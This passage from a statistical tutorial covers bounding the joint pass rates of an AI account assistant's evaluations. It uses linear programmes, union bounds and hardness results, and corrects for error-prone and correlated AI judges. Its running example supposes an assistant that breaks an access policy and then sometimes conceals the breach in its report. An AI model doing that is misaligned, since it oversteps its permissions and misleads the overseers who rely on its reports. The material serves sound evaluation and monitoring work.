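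Checking the pairs one by one can miss a contradiction. Suppose the tests had given 0.85 for "A and B", 0.80 for "A and C" and the original 0.72 for "B and C". Each pair rate is compatible with its two separate rates. But every episode with B or C would then also have A. B and C would both have to fit into the 0.90 of episodes with A, so they would overlap in at least 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.90 = 0.75 of episodes, which is more than 0.72.

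When the programme has no solution, the team should check several possible causes:

- One of the example's three simplifying assumptions may be false. Chance may have shifted the rates, a test may have misjudged some episodes, or the samples may differ in their requests, their conditions or the version of the assistant.
- The definitions may differ. One test of C might forbid false statements, while another also requires the assistant to mention every step it took.
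- The denominators may differ. Someone may have calculated the rate for C only over conversations where the assistant gave a report.
- Someone may have copied a figure wrongly or rounded it too much.

Hansen and colleagues describe two ways to restore consistency. One widens the pass rates into intervals, as little as possible in total, and can account for which figures the user trusts more. The other deletes as few figures as possible.

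In the example with 0.60, both methods point to the test of "B and C". Its rate conflicts with the separate rates for B and C. It also conflicts with the rates for A, "A and B" and "A and C", which imply that B and C occur together in at least 0.80 + 0.75 − 0.90 = 0.65 of episodes. No other rate is involved in both conflicts, so this is the only one whose deletion alone restores consistency. The smallest adjustment is to raise it to 0.65. The team should probably examine that test first, but it may be correct and the other five rates misleading, for example if their samples contained easier requests.

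Finding a solution doesn't show that the rates are correct either. If an error reduced the rate for "B and C" to 0.66, the programme would give the interval [0.65, 0.66], which is narrow and entirely below the interval from the correct figures. A surprisingly narrow interval can mean that the rates are close to contradicting each other.

### Inequalities and comparisons

The programme also accepts inequalities. If the team knew only that B and C occur together in at least 70 per cent of episodes, it would replace the equation for that pair with "cells 1 + 4 ≥ 0.70". The interval for all three properties would then be [0.65, 0.75].

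Hansen and colleagues also allow comparisons between unknown probabilities. For example, an experienced reviewer might judge that when the assistant breaks the policy but completes the task, it admits the breach at least as often as it conceals it. Cell 6 is then no larger than cell 4, so t − 0.67 ≤ 0.72 − t, and t is at most 0.695. The upper end now depends on the reviewer's judgement as well as on the tests.

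### Conditional rates

The company may also want to know how often the assistant reports truthfully when it has broken the access policy. This is a conditional rate, the share of policy-breaking episodes that also have C:

P(C given not A) = P(C and not A) / P(not A) = (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.10 = 0.5

The six tests determine it exactly. But if the company asks the same question only about breaches where the assistant also completed the task, the rate is cell 4 divided by the sum of cells 4 and 6, or (0.72 − t) / 0.05. This equals 1 at t = 0.67 and 0 at t = 0.72. The results from 3,000 conversations are therefore consistent with any rate from 0 to 1, so the assistant might always admit such breaches or never admit them.

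A conditional rate can also be part of the data. Suppose a reviewer reads only policy-breaking conversations and finds truthful reports in a share r of them. Multiplying by the denominator turns this into a linear equation:

P(C and not A) − r × P(not A) = 0

Cells 4 and 7 have the coefficient 1 − r, cells 6 and 8 have −r, and the others have 0. With r = 0.5 and the separate rates for A and C, the equation gives 0.75 for "A and C", the same as the pair test.

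This equation can hide contradictory figures if the programme allows the rate of breaches to be zero. Suppose one reviewer reports that a third of breaches have truthful reports and another that a third have false ones. The two figures can't both be right, because the shares must add up to 1, yet both equations hold if breaches never occur. A programme without the rate for A could therefore return an answer that wrongly assumes the assistant never breaks the policy. Including A's rate of 0.90 exposes the contradiction. Hansen and colleagues mention a stricter standard of consistency for such cases, based on the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

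Conditional targets need more care when the denominator isn't fixed. Of the conversations where at least one thing goes wrong, what share are in the bad cell? The answer is x₆ / (1 − x₁), and both parts depend on t. A ratio of two unknown sums isn't a linear target, but a change of variables due to Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, two specialists in operations research, makes it one:

1. Multiply every cell by the same unknown positive number s, and call the results y₁ to y₈.
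2. Choose s so that the denominator becomes 1, which here means y₂ + … + y₈ = 1.
3. Multiply the right-hand side of every original equation by s. The cells now add up to s instead of 1, the cells with A add up to 0.90s, and so on.
4. Minimise and maximise the numerator, y₆.

All the equations are linear in the y's and s. Since all eight y's add up to s and the last seven add up to 1, y₁ is s − 1. The table's formula for cell 6 gives y₆ = y₁ − 0.67s = 0.33s − 1, which is at least 0 when s is at least 1/0.33. Similarly, y₄ = 0.72s − y₁ = 1 − 0.28s, which is at least 0 when s is at most 1/0.28. The other cells don't narrow this range. At these two limits y₆ is 0 and 0.179, so up to about 18 per cent of the conversations with a fault could be in the bad cell. Dividing the y's by s recovers the original cell probabilities.

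A fact about one particular conversation belongs in the target. If a monitor shows that the assistant has just broken the policy, the quantity to bound is the probability of C given not A, with the original equations unchanged. Adding "P(not A) = 1" to the equations would contradict the rate of 0.90 for A, which describes the assistant in general. Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues use this distinction in *Difficulties of Conditioning and Conditional Independence in Probabilistic Satisfiability* to answer an objection from the philosopher Cohen. In Cohen's example, a falling barometer favours rain, an east wind favours dry weather, and both signs appear on the same day. Adding both signs to the equations as certainties produces a contradiction. Conditioning the target on them gives an interval from 0 to 1 for rain, because the data don't cover the two signs together.

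### Pinference, a working implementation

Porta Mana (2025), in *Pinference*, provides Hailperin's procedure as a free package for the statistical language R. Its one function, inferP, accepts a target and any number of equations or inequalities, including conditional rates. For the account assistant, one would enter:

```
inferP(
  target = P(A & B & C | I),
  P(A | I) == 0.90,
  P(B | I) == 0.85,
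  P(C | I) == 0.80,
  P(A & B | I) == 0.80,
  P(B & C | I) == 0.72,
  P(A & C | I) == 0.75
)
```

The vertical bar means "given", and I stands for the background information, which here is the assistant's configuration and the stated set of requests. The results should be 0.67 and 0.72. The target becomes P(B & -A & -C | I) for the bad cell and P(C | -A & I) for truthful reporting after a breach.

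*Probability bounds of logical expressions*, R-universe's tutorial for the inferP package, shows how a single assumption can narrow an interval of probabilities to one value. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it. The usual answer, that the remaining door hides the car with probability 2/3, depends on the host having no preference between the two goat doors when the contestant has picked the car. Without this assumption, inferP returns the interval from 1/2 to 1, so switching is still at least as good as staying.

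The function returns NA, R's marker for a missing value, if the constraints contradict each other or if the condition in the target is contradictory, such as "B and not B". The output doesn't include a certificate or identify the conflicting rates, so the user has to work those out separately.

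## Which overlapping tests narrow the interval, and the cost of computing it

The six tests put the rate for "A and B and C" between 0.67 and 0.72, but the team didn't need all of them. The table shows the sharp interval for each choice of pair tests, given the three separate rates.

| Pair tests added | Interval for "A and B and C" | Width |
|---|---|---|
| none | [0.55, 0.80] | 0.25 |
| A and B | [0.60, 0.80] | 0.20 |
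| A and C | [0.60, 0.75] | 0.15 |
| B and C | [0.62, 0.72] | 0.10 |
| A and B; A and C | [0.65, 0.75] | 0.10 |
| A and B; B and C | [0.67, 0.72] | 0.05 |
| A and C; B and C | [0.67, 0.72] | 0.05 |
| all three | [0.67, 0.72] | 0.05 |

The upper end is always the lowest rate measured so far for a property or a pair. The lower end depends on how often two properties fail together. With only the separate rates, it is 0.55, which assumes that no two failures occur in the same episode. Pair tests give the joint failure rate, which is 1 − 0.90 − 0.85 + 0.80 = 0.05 for A and B, 0.05 for A and C, and 0.07 for B and C. Two failures in the same episode make only one episode fail instead of two, so the lower end rises by the joint failure rate. The "B and C" test raises it from 0.55 to 0.62, and adding the "A and B" test raises it to 0.67.

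The third joint failure rate can't be added in the same way. An episode where all three properties fail has three failing pairs but only two surplus failures, so adding all three rates would count one failure too many.

Even so, the third test did not narrow the interval only because its result was 0.75. After "A and B" and "B and C", the rate for "A and C" could have been anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. That rate must be between 0.70 and 0.75 if the assistant does everything right in 67 per cent of episodes, and between 0.75 and 0.80 if it does so in 72 per cent. Only 0.75 is compatible with both ends of the interval. A result of 0.78 would have narrowed the interval to [0.70, 0.72], and 0.72 would have narrowed it to [0.67, 0.69].

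A test that doesn't narrow the interval for one property may determine another exactly. The test of "A and C" fixes the share of policy breaches that the assistant reports truthfully at 0.5. Without it, that share could be anything from 0 to 1. The test also helps when the rates come from finite samples, because it gives a second estimate of each end of the interval.

### Choosing the next test

The same reasoning can guide the choice of tests before anyone runs them:

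1. Solve the programme for the combined property with the rates known so far.
2. For each test the team could run next, solve the programme with that test's pair as the target. This gives the range of results the test could return.
3. Add several values from that range, one at a time, as a new equation, and note the width of the interval that each leaves for the combined property.
4. Compare the tests by the largest width they could leave, and weigh this against their cost.

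Starting from the three separate rates, testing A and B together could leave an interval up to 0.20 wide. Testing A and C together leaves a width of 0.15 whatever the result, and testing B and C together leaves 0.10, so the team should test B and C first. When all three properties have high pass rates, it is generally best to leave out the one with the highest, because the remaining width is then at most that property's failure rate.

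After the "B and C" test gives 0.72, testing "A and B" could still leave an interval 0.10 wide, but testing "A and C" would leave one at most 0.08 wide. The procedure therefore picks "A and C", and the result of 0.75 narrows the interval to [0.67, 0.72].

Comparing tests by the largest interval width each could leave is cautious. A team with some idea of the likely results could compare average widths instead, but its choice of test would then depend on its guesses. If the evaluators can judge all three properties in the same episodes, that test is also an option, and it reduces the interval to a single value.

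### A lower end from a tree of pairs

With more properties, the rule about surplus failures becomes a formula for the probability that at least one of several events occurs. Hunter (1976), in *An upper bound for the probability of a union*, derived it from graph theory, and Worsley rediscovered it in 1982. Draw each event as a point and join some pairs with lines, so that all the points are connected but no lines form a loop. Such a drawing is called a spanning tree, and n points need n − 1 lines. If fᵢ is the probability of event i, and fᵢⱼ the probability that i and j both occur, then

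P(at least one event) ≤ Σ fᵢ − Σ fᵢⱼ,

where the second sum covers only the pairs in the tree.

This holds because an episode in which m of the events occur still counts at least once after the subtraction. It adds m to the first sum, and at most m − 1 of the tree's lines join the points for those events, because the tree has no loops.

The best tree has the largest total. Joseph Kruskal's algorithm finds it by taking the pairs from the highest joint probability to the lowest and skipping any pair that would close a loop. For the assistant's failures, the tree consists of "B and C" (0.07) and either of the other pairs (0.05 each). At least one property fails in at most 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.33 of episodes, so all three hold in at least 0.67.

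In Veneziani's example with six events, the separate probabilities add up to 1.716. Kruskal's algorithm takes the pairs 3–5 (0.201), 1–5 (0.190) and 5–6 (0.189), skips 1–3 (0.168) because it would close a loop through 5, and finishes with 2–5 (0.156) and 4–6 (0.089). Hunter's formula then gives 1.716 − 0.825 = 0.891. Veneziani's bound of 0.813 improves on this and other older bounds, so Hunter's bound can be improved when the evaluators know more pairs than the tree uses. *Optimality conditions for Hunter's bound* proves that it can't be improved if they know only the pairs in the tree.

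A few pair tests can therefore raise the lower end considerably. Suppose the ten properties with pass rates of 0.95 have a pass rate of 0.92 for every pair, so that any two properties fail together in 0.02 of episodes. Nine pair tests that form a tree raise the lower end from 0.50 to 0.50 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.68. The other 36 pair tests don't raise it further.

Evaluators who also know how often three events occur together can get a tighter bound than the tree gives. *Probability Bounds with Cherry Trees*, by András Prékopa and József Bukszár, does this using graphs that join each new point to two earlier ones.

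### An upper end from two sums

Dawson and Sankoff found a lower bound for the same probability in 1967. It uses only two numbers, the sum S₁ of all the separate probabilities and the sum S₂ of all the pair probabilities. Let s be 2 plus the whole-number part of 2S₂/S₁. Then

P(at least one event) ≥ 2S₁/s − 2S₂/(s(s − 1)).

An episode with m events adds m to S₁ and m(m − 1)/2 to S₂. Its contribution to the right-hand side is therefore

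1 − (s − m)(s − 1 − m)/(s(s − 1)).

The two factors in the numerator are consecutive whole numbers, so their product is never negative and the episode contributes at most 1. An episode with no events contributes 0. The inequality holds for every whole number s from 2 upwards, and the rule above gives the best s.

For the assistant's failures, S₁ = 0.45 and S₂ = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.17. Since 0.34/0.45 is less than 1, s is 2, and at least one property fails in at least 0.45 − 0.17 = 0.28 of episodes. All three properties therefore hold in at most 0.72 of episodes, which is the exact upper end of the interval.

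For the ten properties, S₁ = 0.50, S₂ = 45 × 0.02 = 0.90 and s = 5. At least one property therefore fails in at least 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11 of episodes, so all ten hold together in at most 0.89. With only the nine tests in the tree, the upper limit would be 0.92. In this example, the remaining 36 tests lower the upper end by 0.03 without changing the lower end, so a team that mainly wants a guaranteed minimum could reasonably skip them.

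Adding up the rates discards information about which events they belong to. Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara (2000) kept more of this information in *A lower bound on the probability of a finite union of events* by using each event's own probability and the sum of its pair probabilities. They proved their bound is always at least as good as Dawson and Sankoff's. In one of their examples, from which Veneziani took her six events, the true probability is 0.674, Dawson and Sankoff's formula gives 0.615, and Kuai and colleagues' gives 0.623.

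### Prékopa's programme on counts

Prékopa turned the idea behind these sums into a linear programme of its own. Its unknowns are v₀ to vₙ, where vᵢ is the probability that exactly i of the n events occur. An episode with i events contains i(i − 1)/2 pairs, so the equations are

- v₀ + v₁ + … + vₙ = 1
- Σ i vᵢ = S₁
- Σ [i(i − 1)/2] vᵢ = S₂

Sums over triples or larger groups give more equations of the same form. Prékopa bounded the probability that at least one event occurs in 1988. *Sharp Bounds on Probabilities Using Linear Programming* (1990) extends his method to the probabilities that exactly r events and at least r events occur.

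Let w be the probability that all three of the assistant's properties fail. The equations then give

- v₃ = w
- v₂ = 0.17 − 3w
- v₁ = 0.11 + 3w
- v₀ = 0.72 − w

None of these can be negative, so w is between 0 and 0.17/3, or about 0.057. The rate for "A and B and C" is v₀, so its interval is [0.663, 0.72]. The lower end is slightly below the exact 0.67 because w can't exceed the rate at which any pair of failures coincides, and that rate is only 0.05 for two of the pairs. The programme on counts can't apply this limit because it includes only the total for the three pairs.

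Prékopa's bounds are sharp if only S₁ and S₂ are known. They are also sharp when all the separate rates are equal and all the pair rates are equal, as with the ten properties. Averaging any joint distribution with those rates over every reordering of the properties changes neither the rates nor the counts, so keeping only the counts doesn't loosen the bounds. The interval [0.68, 0.89] is therefore exact, and the programme that confirms it has eleven unknowns.

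### How fast the cells multiply

Real pass rates are rarely so uniform, and the general programme has one unknown for each of the 2ⁿ cells.

| Properties | Cells | Equations with every separate and pair rate | Unknowns in the programme on counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 21 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 466 | 31 |

Ordinary software can easily handle ten properties. With twenty, the programme is large but still possible to write down. With thirty, storing one eight-byte number per cell takes more than 8 gigabytes, and the equations take more.

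A cleverer method might avoid listing the cells, so their number alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Computer scientists studied this question for the whole family of probabilistic satisfiability problems. In 1986, Nils Nilsson set out a logic in which sentences have probabilities instead of being true or false. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou gave the problem its standard form in 1988. The input is a list of clauses, such as "A or not C", each with a probability, and the question is whether any joint distribution gives the clauses exactly those probabilities. Finding the interval for a further sentence is the optimisation version.

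If every clause has probability 1, the question becomes whether at least one cell makes all the clauses true. This is ordinary satisfiability, the best-known NP-hard problem. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Such a method for one NP-hard problem could also be used to solve many other problems in polynomial time, which nobody has yet managed to do. Kavvadias and Papadimitriou later showed that probabilistic satisfiability stays NP-hard even if each clause contains at most two properties and no "not".

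### Column generation

The best solution to the programme never needs many cells. Some optimal joint distribution always has at most as many non-zero cells as there are equations, so for thirty properties 466 cells are enough out of about a billion. Column generation, named after the column of coefficients that belongs to each cell, looks for the useful ones:

1. Start with a small set of cells that can reproduce the pass rates.
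2. Solve the programme with only those cells and take the weights from its dual.
3. Search all the cells for one where these weights break the requirement for a certificate.
4. If there is such a cell, add it and return to step 2. If there is none, the bound is exact and the weights prove it.

For the lower end of the assistant's interval, suppose the programme starts with cells 1 to 7, leaving out cell 8, where all three properties fail. The six rates then force cell 1 to be 0.72. The dual weights are +1 for the total, −1 for each separate rate and +1 for each pair rate. Only the total's weight applies in cell 8, so the sum there is 1, but a certificate for a lower bound allows at most 0. Adding cell 8 lowers the minimum to 0.67. The new weights are those of the certificate P(A and B) + P(B and C) − P(B), so the search ends.

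Step 3 is the hard part. With separate and pair rates, the sum of the weights in a cell is a quadratic function of n yes-or-no variables. Maximising such a function is NP-hard in general, as Boros and Lee (2021) point out in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*. A quick, imperfect search may find cells to add in the early rounds, but the last round requires proof that no cells are left to add.

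Stopping early is dangerous because it leaves the interval too narrow. In the example, stopping after the first round would have given 0.72 as the lower end. If the team can show that no cell breaks the requirement by more than some amount d, it can correct the bound by subtracting d from the weight of the total. This makes the weights valid everywhere and lowers the bound by d. In the example, d is 1, so the corrected bound is useless, but d may be small near the end of a long search.

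### Smaller programmes that err on the wide side

Another approach combines cells into groups and gives each group one unknown. Every real joint distribution satisfies this smaller programme, so the programme's interval contains the exact interval. Prékopa's programme on counts is the simplest case. Boros and Lee examined two finer groupings.

The coarser of these, by Prékopa and Gao, has an unknown for each event i and each count k, equal to the probability that exactly k events occur and i is one of them. Ten events give 100 unknowns. Boros and Lee proved exactly which extra inequalities the grouping needs. When exactly k events occur and i is among them, k − 1 others occur too, so for each k the unknowns of the other events must add up to at least k − 1 times the unknown for i. Without this condition, the programme can return probabilities that no joint distribution has.

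Qiu, Ahmed and Dey (2013), in *Strengthened Bounds for the Probability of k-Out-Of-n Events*, had already added these inequalities to bound the probability that at least k of n events occur. They also searched for cases where the inequalities matter most. In one, with ten events and the rates for all single events, pairs and triples, the inequalities raised the lower bound for at least four events from 0.214 to 0.860, the exact bound. The gains were much smaller in the examples they took from earlier work.

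The finer grouping, by Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, also records which pairs occur at each count. Boros and Lee showed that adding every inequality from a certain family makes it exact, but that family grows exponentially. They therefore added only some of the inequalities that involve four events. The table shows the average gap between the bounds for "at least one event" and the exact bounds, as a percentage of the exact bound.

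| Programme | Upper bound, 10 events | Lower bound, 10 events | Upper bound, 15 events | Lower bound, 15 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prékopa and Gao | 8.83 | 2.00 | 13.9 | 1.91 |
| with the extra inequalities | 6.52 | 0.98 | 11.1 | 1.60 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.57 | 1.57 | 2.47 | 1.58 |
| with some four-event inequalities | 0.55 | 1.57 | 1.81 | 1.47 |

Boros and Lee ran the first two programmes and the last two in separate experiments, so small differences between the two pairs mean little, but the improvement in the upper bound is far too large to be explained that way. Subtracting the upper bound on "at least one failure" from one gives the lower bound on "everything right", so the finer grouping helps most with the figure that a cautious buyer needs. For fifteen events, the finer grouping has 1,485 unknowns, compared with 32,768 if every combination of outcomes has its own cell.

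### The hardness proof of 2026

Kaski and colleagues proved in 2026 that both the smallest and the largest possible probability of "at least one event" are NP-hard to compute, even when the rates are known to be consistent and cover only single events and pairs. Earlier work had not shown that the exact interval was hard to find. Researchers knew that it is NP-hard to decide whether a list of rates is consistent, but rates measured on one common set of episodes are consistent by construction, apart from errors, so the interval might still have been easy to compute for them.

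Their proof for the smallest probability starts from a network of n points. Each point becomes an event with probability 1/n, and events whose points are joined never occur together. These probabilities are always consistent, because the n events could occur one at a time. Minimizing the probability of at least one event requires making the events occur together as much as possible, using only groups with no joined points. This is fractional colouring, a known NP-hard problem.

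Suppose five kinds of failure are arranged in a ring, and each occurs in 20 per cent of episodes but never in the same episode as either neighbour. At most two kinds can then occur in the same episode. The five rates add up to 100 per cent, so at least half of the episodes contain a failure. Exactly half is possible if each of the five non-neighbouring pairs occurs in 10 per cent of episodes. This minimum is easy to compute for a ring of five, but no known method computes it quickly for every large network of failures that exclude each other.

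Kaski and colleagues show that a fast method for computing the largest probability could also decide whether a network contains k points that are all joined to one another, which is another NP-hard problem. The rate for every pair is already known in this part of the proof, so running all the missing pair tests doesn't make the calculation easy in general.

The result carries over to "all n properties hold", since that is the opposite of "at least one fails". It almost certainly rules out a polynomial-time method that finds the exact interval for every set of pair rates. A short formula that is always sharp is just as unlikely, because evaluating it would be a fast way to find the interval.

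Moderate cases can still be solved exactly. Boros and Lee computed exact bounds for up to eighteen events, or 262,144 cells, to measure the errors of their smaller programmes. Kaski and colleagues note that the calculation is easy if the rate at which each combination of events occurs together is known, though thirty properties would require more than a billion rates.

Evaluators can also choose which pairs to test, an advantage the theorem doesn't account for. With thirty properties, 29 pair tests that form a tree are enough for Hunter's formula to give the sharp lower end for "all thirty hold" with a single subtraction. Pairs likely to fail together should go into the tree first, since each pair in the tree raises the lower end by its joint failure rate.

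## Tests that misread the property, from Rogan and Gladen to AI judges

All the intervals so far assume that a conversation passes a test exactly when it has the property. Suppose the team tests for C with an AI judge, a language model that reads each transcript and decides whether the assistant reported truthfully. The judge will pass some false reports and fail some true ones, so the share of conversations with truthful reports may be higher or lower than the pass rate of 0.80.

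### Sensitivity, specificity and the correction of 1978

A test's sensitivity is the share of episodes with the property that it passes. Its specificity is the share of episodes without the property that it fails. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, 1,700 conversations might turn out like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reports truthfully | 1,330 | 70 | 1,400 |
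| Assistant doesn't | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 1,360 | 340 | 1,700 |

The judge passes 0.80 of the conversations, but the assistant reports truthfully in 1,400 of them, or about 0.82. The team sees only the bottom row, so it has to work backwards. Let p be the pass rate, θ the true rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. Passes come from episodes with the property that the judge reads correctly and episodes without it that the judge misreads:

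p = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1) = (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.85 ≈ 0.82

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) is about medical screening, where the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same equation for AI judges.

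*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's errors make the pass rate too low when the true rate is above (1 − b) / (2 − a − b) and too high when it is below. For the judge of C, the turning point is 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.67. The more true reports an assistant produces, the more the judge wrongly rejects and the fewer false ones it wrongly accepts, so its errors make assistants look more alike than they are. With this judge, an improvement of 10 percentage points in the true rate raises the pass rate by only 8.5 points.

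The correction fails if a + b = 1, because the judge then passes episodes equally often whether or not they have the property. It can also return impossible rates. A pass rate of 0.97 would give a true rate of 1.02, which would mean that chance distorted the pass rate or the assumed error rates are wrong.

To estimate a and b, evaluators need a calibration sample, a set of episodes that both the judge and trusted human reviewers have labelled. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two rates were close. The corrected intervals, which also allow for sampling error in the calibration sample, contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

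### Estimating errors without known answers

Trusted labels are expensive, but *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates without them, and applies the method to patient records. The data-labelling company Toloka describes the method as two alternating steps. The first uses the current error rates to estimate how probable each answer is for each item, and the second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates.

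The method relies on the assumption that raters err independently given the truth. For example, suppose two judges rate the same episodes, and each is wrong in a share e of them, whatever the truth. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 2e(1 − e) of the episodes. If they disagree in 18 per cent, a team can infer that each is wrong in 10 per cent, provided both are right more often than not.

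Now suppose each judge is still wrong in 10 per cent of episodes, but half of each judge's errors fall in episodes that the other also gets wrong. Both judges are wrong in 5 per cent of episodes, and each is wrong alone in another 5 per cent, so they disagree in only 10 per cent. The same formula would put each error rate at about 5.3 per cent, roughly half the true figure. If the judges made all their errors in the same episodes, they would never disagree, and the formula would put their error rates at zero.

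AI judges do share errors, probably in part because developers train them in similar ways on similar data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A group of n judges with an average error correlation of r provides about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these ten are equivalent to about 3.5. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers, so using judges from several companies doesn't solve the problem.

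In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1 per cent), although independence predicts fewer than one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge. Its data fit several explanations, including shared training, judges that read instructions too literally, and human raters who followed unwritten conventions.

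The Dawid–Skene method would therefore probably make a panel of AI judges look more accurate than it is. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids assuming independence by finding every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their responses, including those with correlated errors. Disagreement still puts a lower bound on the judges' errors. If two judges give opposite verdicts in 30 per cent of episodes, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of at least 15 per cent across all episodes. Agreement doesn't show that the judges are accurate, because they may both be wrong.

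### Bounds from a limit on the errors

A team that can't justify exact error rates may still be able to justify a limit on them. The economists Horowitz and Manski showed in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995) that such a limit is often enough to bound the quantity of interest. Their earlier working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), gives the bounds for probabilities. If at most a share λ of the observations are wrong and the errors may fall anywhere, which Horowitz and Manski call corrupted data, the true rate is between p − λ and p + λ, cut off at 0 and 1, where p is the observed rate. For example, if the observed pass rate is 0.80 and at most 3 per cent of the results are wrong, the true pass rate is between 0.77 and 0.83.

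They obtain a narrower interval for contaminated data, where errors occur regardless of the observations' true values. The true rate is then between (p − λ) / (1 − λ) and p / (1 − λ), or about 0.794 and 0.825 in the example. This assumption might suit a logging fault that replaced verdicts at random, but it doesn't suit a judge that errs more often on false reports, because its errors depend on whether the report is true.

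Molinari (2008), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions with Misclassified Data*, worked directly with the probabilities of each kind of misreading, arranged in a matrix that turns the true distribution into the observed one. Anything the analyst knows about the errors restricts which matrices are allowed, and a true distribution is possible if at least one allowed matrix turns it into the observed one. For a yes-or-no property, the matrix contains only the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements.

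### What verdicts alone leave open

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) applies this line of work to panels of AI judges. A panel may be one model asked the same question several times, several models asked once each, or several models asked repeatedly. The paper allows any dependence among the verdicts, because language models share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment procedures.

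They begin by proving that verdicts without any information about accuracy leave the true rate anywhere from 0 to 1. Let u be a complete pattern of verdicts, such as "pass, pass, fail" from three judges. Let P(u) be how often the pattern occurs, and let Q₁(u) and Q₀(u) be how often it occurs among episodes with and without the property. Then

P(u) = θQ₁(u) + (1 − θ)Q₀(u)

If Q₁ and Q₀ both equal P, the right-hand side is θP(u) + (1 − θ)P(u) = P(u) for every θ. So whatever the true rate is, the verdicts could have come from a panel that passes episodes equally often whether or not they have the property. Adding more judges or episodes changes P, but the argument still holds.

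Assuming that episodes with the property pass at least as often as those without it also doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal. Confidence intervals don't solve the problem either, since Chen and colleagues show that any method that covers the true rate 95 per cent of the time in all such cases must give intervals with an average length of at least 0.95.

Minimum levels of accuracy rule out the uninformative panel. Suppose a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. The bounds follow from the two extreme cases:

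- Episodes with the property contribute at least aθ to the pass rate, so p ≥ aθ and θ ≤ p / a.
- Episodes with the property contribute at most θ, and those without it at most (1 − b)(1 − θ). So p ≤ θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), which gives θ ≥ (p + b − 1) / b.

If 0.95 and 0.90 are minimums for the judge of C, the true rate is between 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78 and 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84. It is at the lower end if the judge passes every true report and as many false ones as the 0.90 minimum allows, and at the upper end if the judge fails every false report and as many true ones as the 0.95 minimum allows. Both cases fit the pass rate, so the interval is sharp.

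When a score can take more than two values, its full distribution can give a narrower interval than its average alone. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues asked a model each question five times and used the share of positive answers as the score. The true rate was 0.65, and the average accuracy was at least 0.70 in both directions. The average score gave an interval of [0.383, 0.812], while the full distribution gave [0.479, 0.784].

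They also tested the bounds on 1,000 expert-labelled responses, 65 per cent of them toxic. Three language models, all now several generations old, had labelled the same responses. A positive verdict here means "toxic".

| Judge | Share it called toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.562 | 0.795 | 0.871 | [0.497, 0.707] |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.483 | 0.662 | 0.849 | [0.391, 0.730] |
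| Claude-2 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.863 | [0.156, 0.789] |

All three intervals contain 0.65, though every judge called too few responses toxic. For these data, given only minimum accuracies for each judge, adding the other two judges doesn't narrow GPT-4's interval, even when a linear programme uses the joint distribution of all the verdicts. Chen and colleagues treat the table's interval as a benchmark because they estimated the accuracies on the same responses. With cautious lower limits for the accuracies, the interval widens to [0.468, 0.744].

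Discarding the judges' names widens the interval more. If the analyst keeps only the number of positive votes for each response, the interval is [0.348, 0.731], nearly twice as wide as the best one in the table. For another 28,194 responses, only the vote counts were available, and the same calculation gave [0.554, 1].

### Truth and verdict in one programme

The linear programme must distinguish the truth from the verdicts to combine several imperfect tests. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) gives each combination of a true value and an observed value its own unknown. The observed shares become equations, and the assumptions about errors become further linear conditions. The resulting bounds are sharp for the same reason as in Hailperin's programme.

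The account assistant has eight truth cells, and the six tests can return 64 patterns of verdicts, which makes 512 combined cells. But each pass rate and each error limit concerns only one test, so a smaller programme gives the same interval. It keeps the eight truth cells and adds two unknowns for each test i:

- mᵢ, the share of all episodes that have the tested property but fail the test
- fᵢ, the share of all episodes that lack the tested property but pass the test

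Let Tᵢ be the true rate for test i, which is a sum of truth cells as before. The pass rate is then

pᵢ = Tᵢ − mᵢ + fᵢ

with mᵢ between 0 and Tᵢ, and fᵢ between 0 and 1 − Tᵢ. What the team knows about the errors enters as follows:

- The verdict is wrong in at most 3 per cent of episodes: mᵢ + fᵢ ≤ 0.03.
- The sensitivity is at least a: mᵢ ≤ (1 − a)Tᵢ.
- The specificity is at least b: fᵢ ≤ (1 − b)(1 − Tᵢ).

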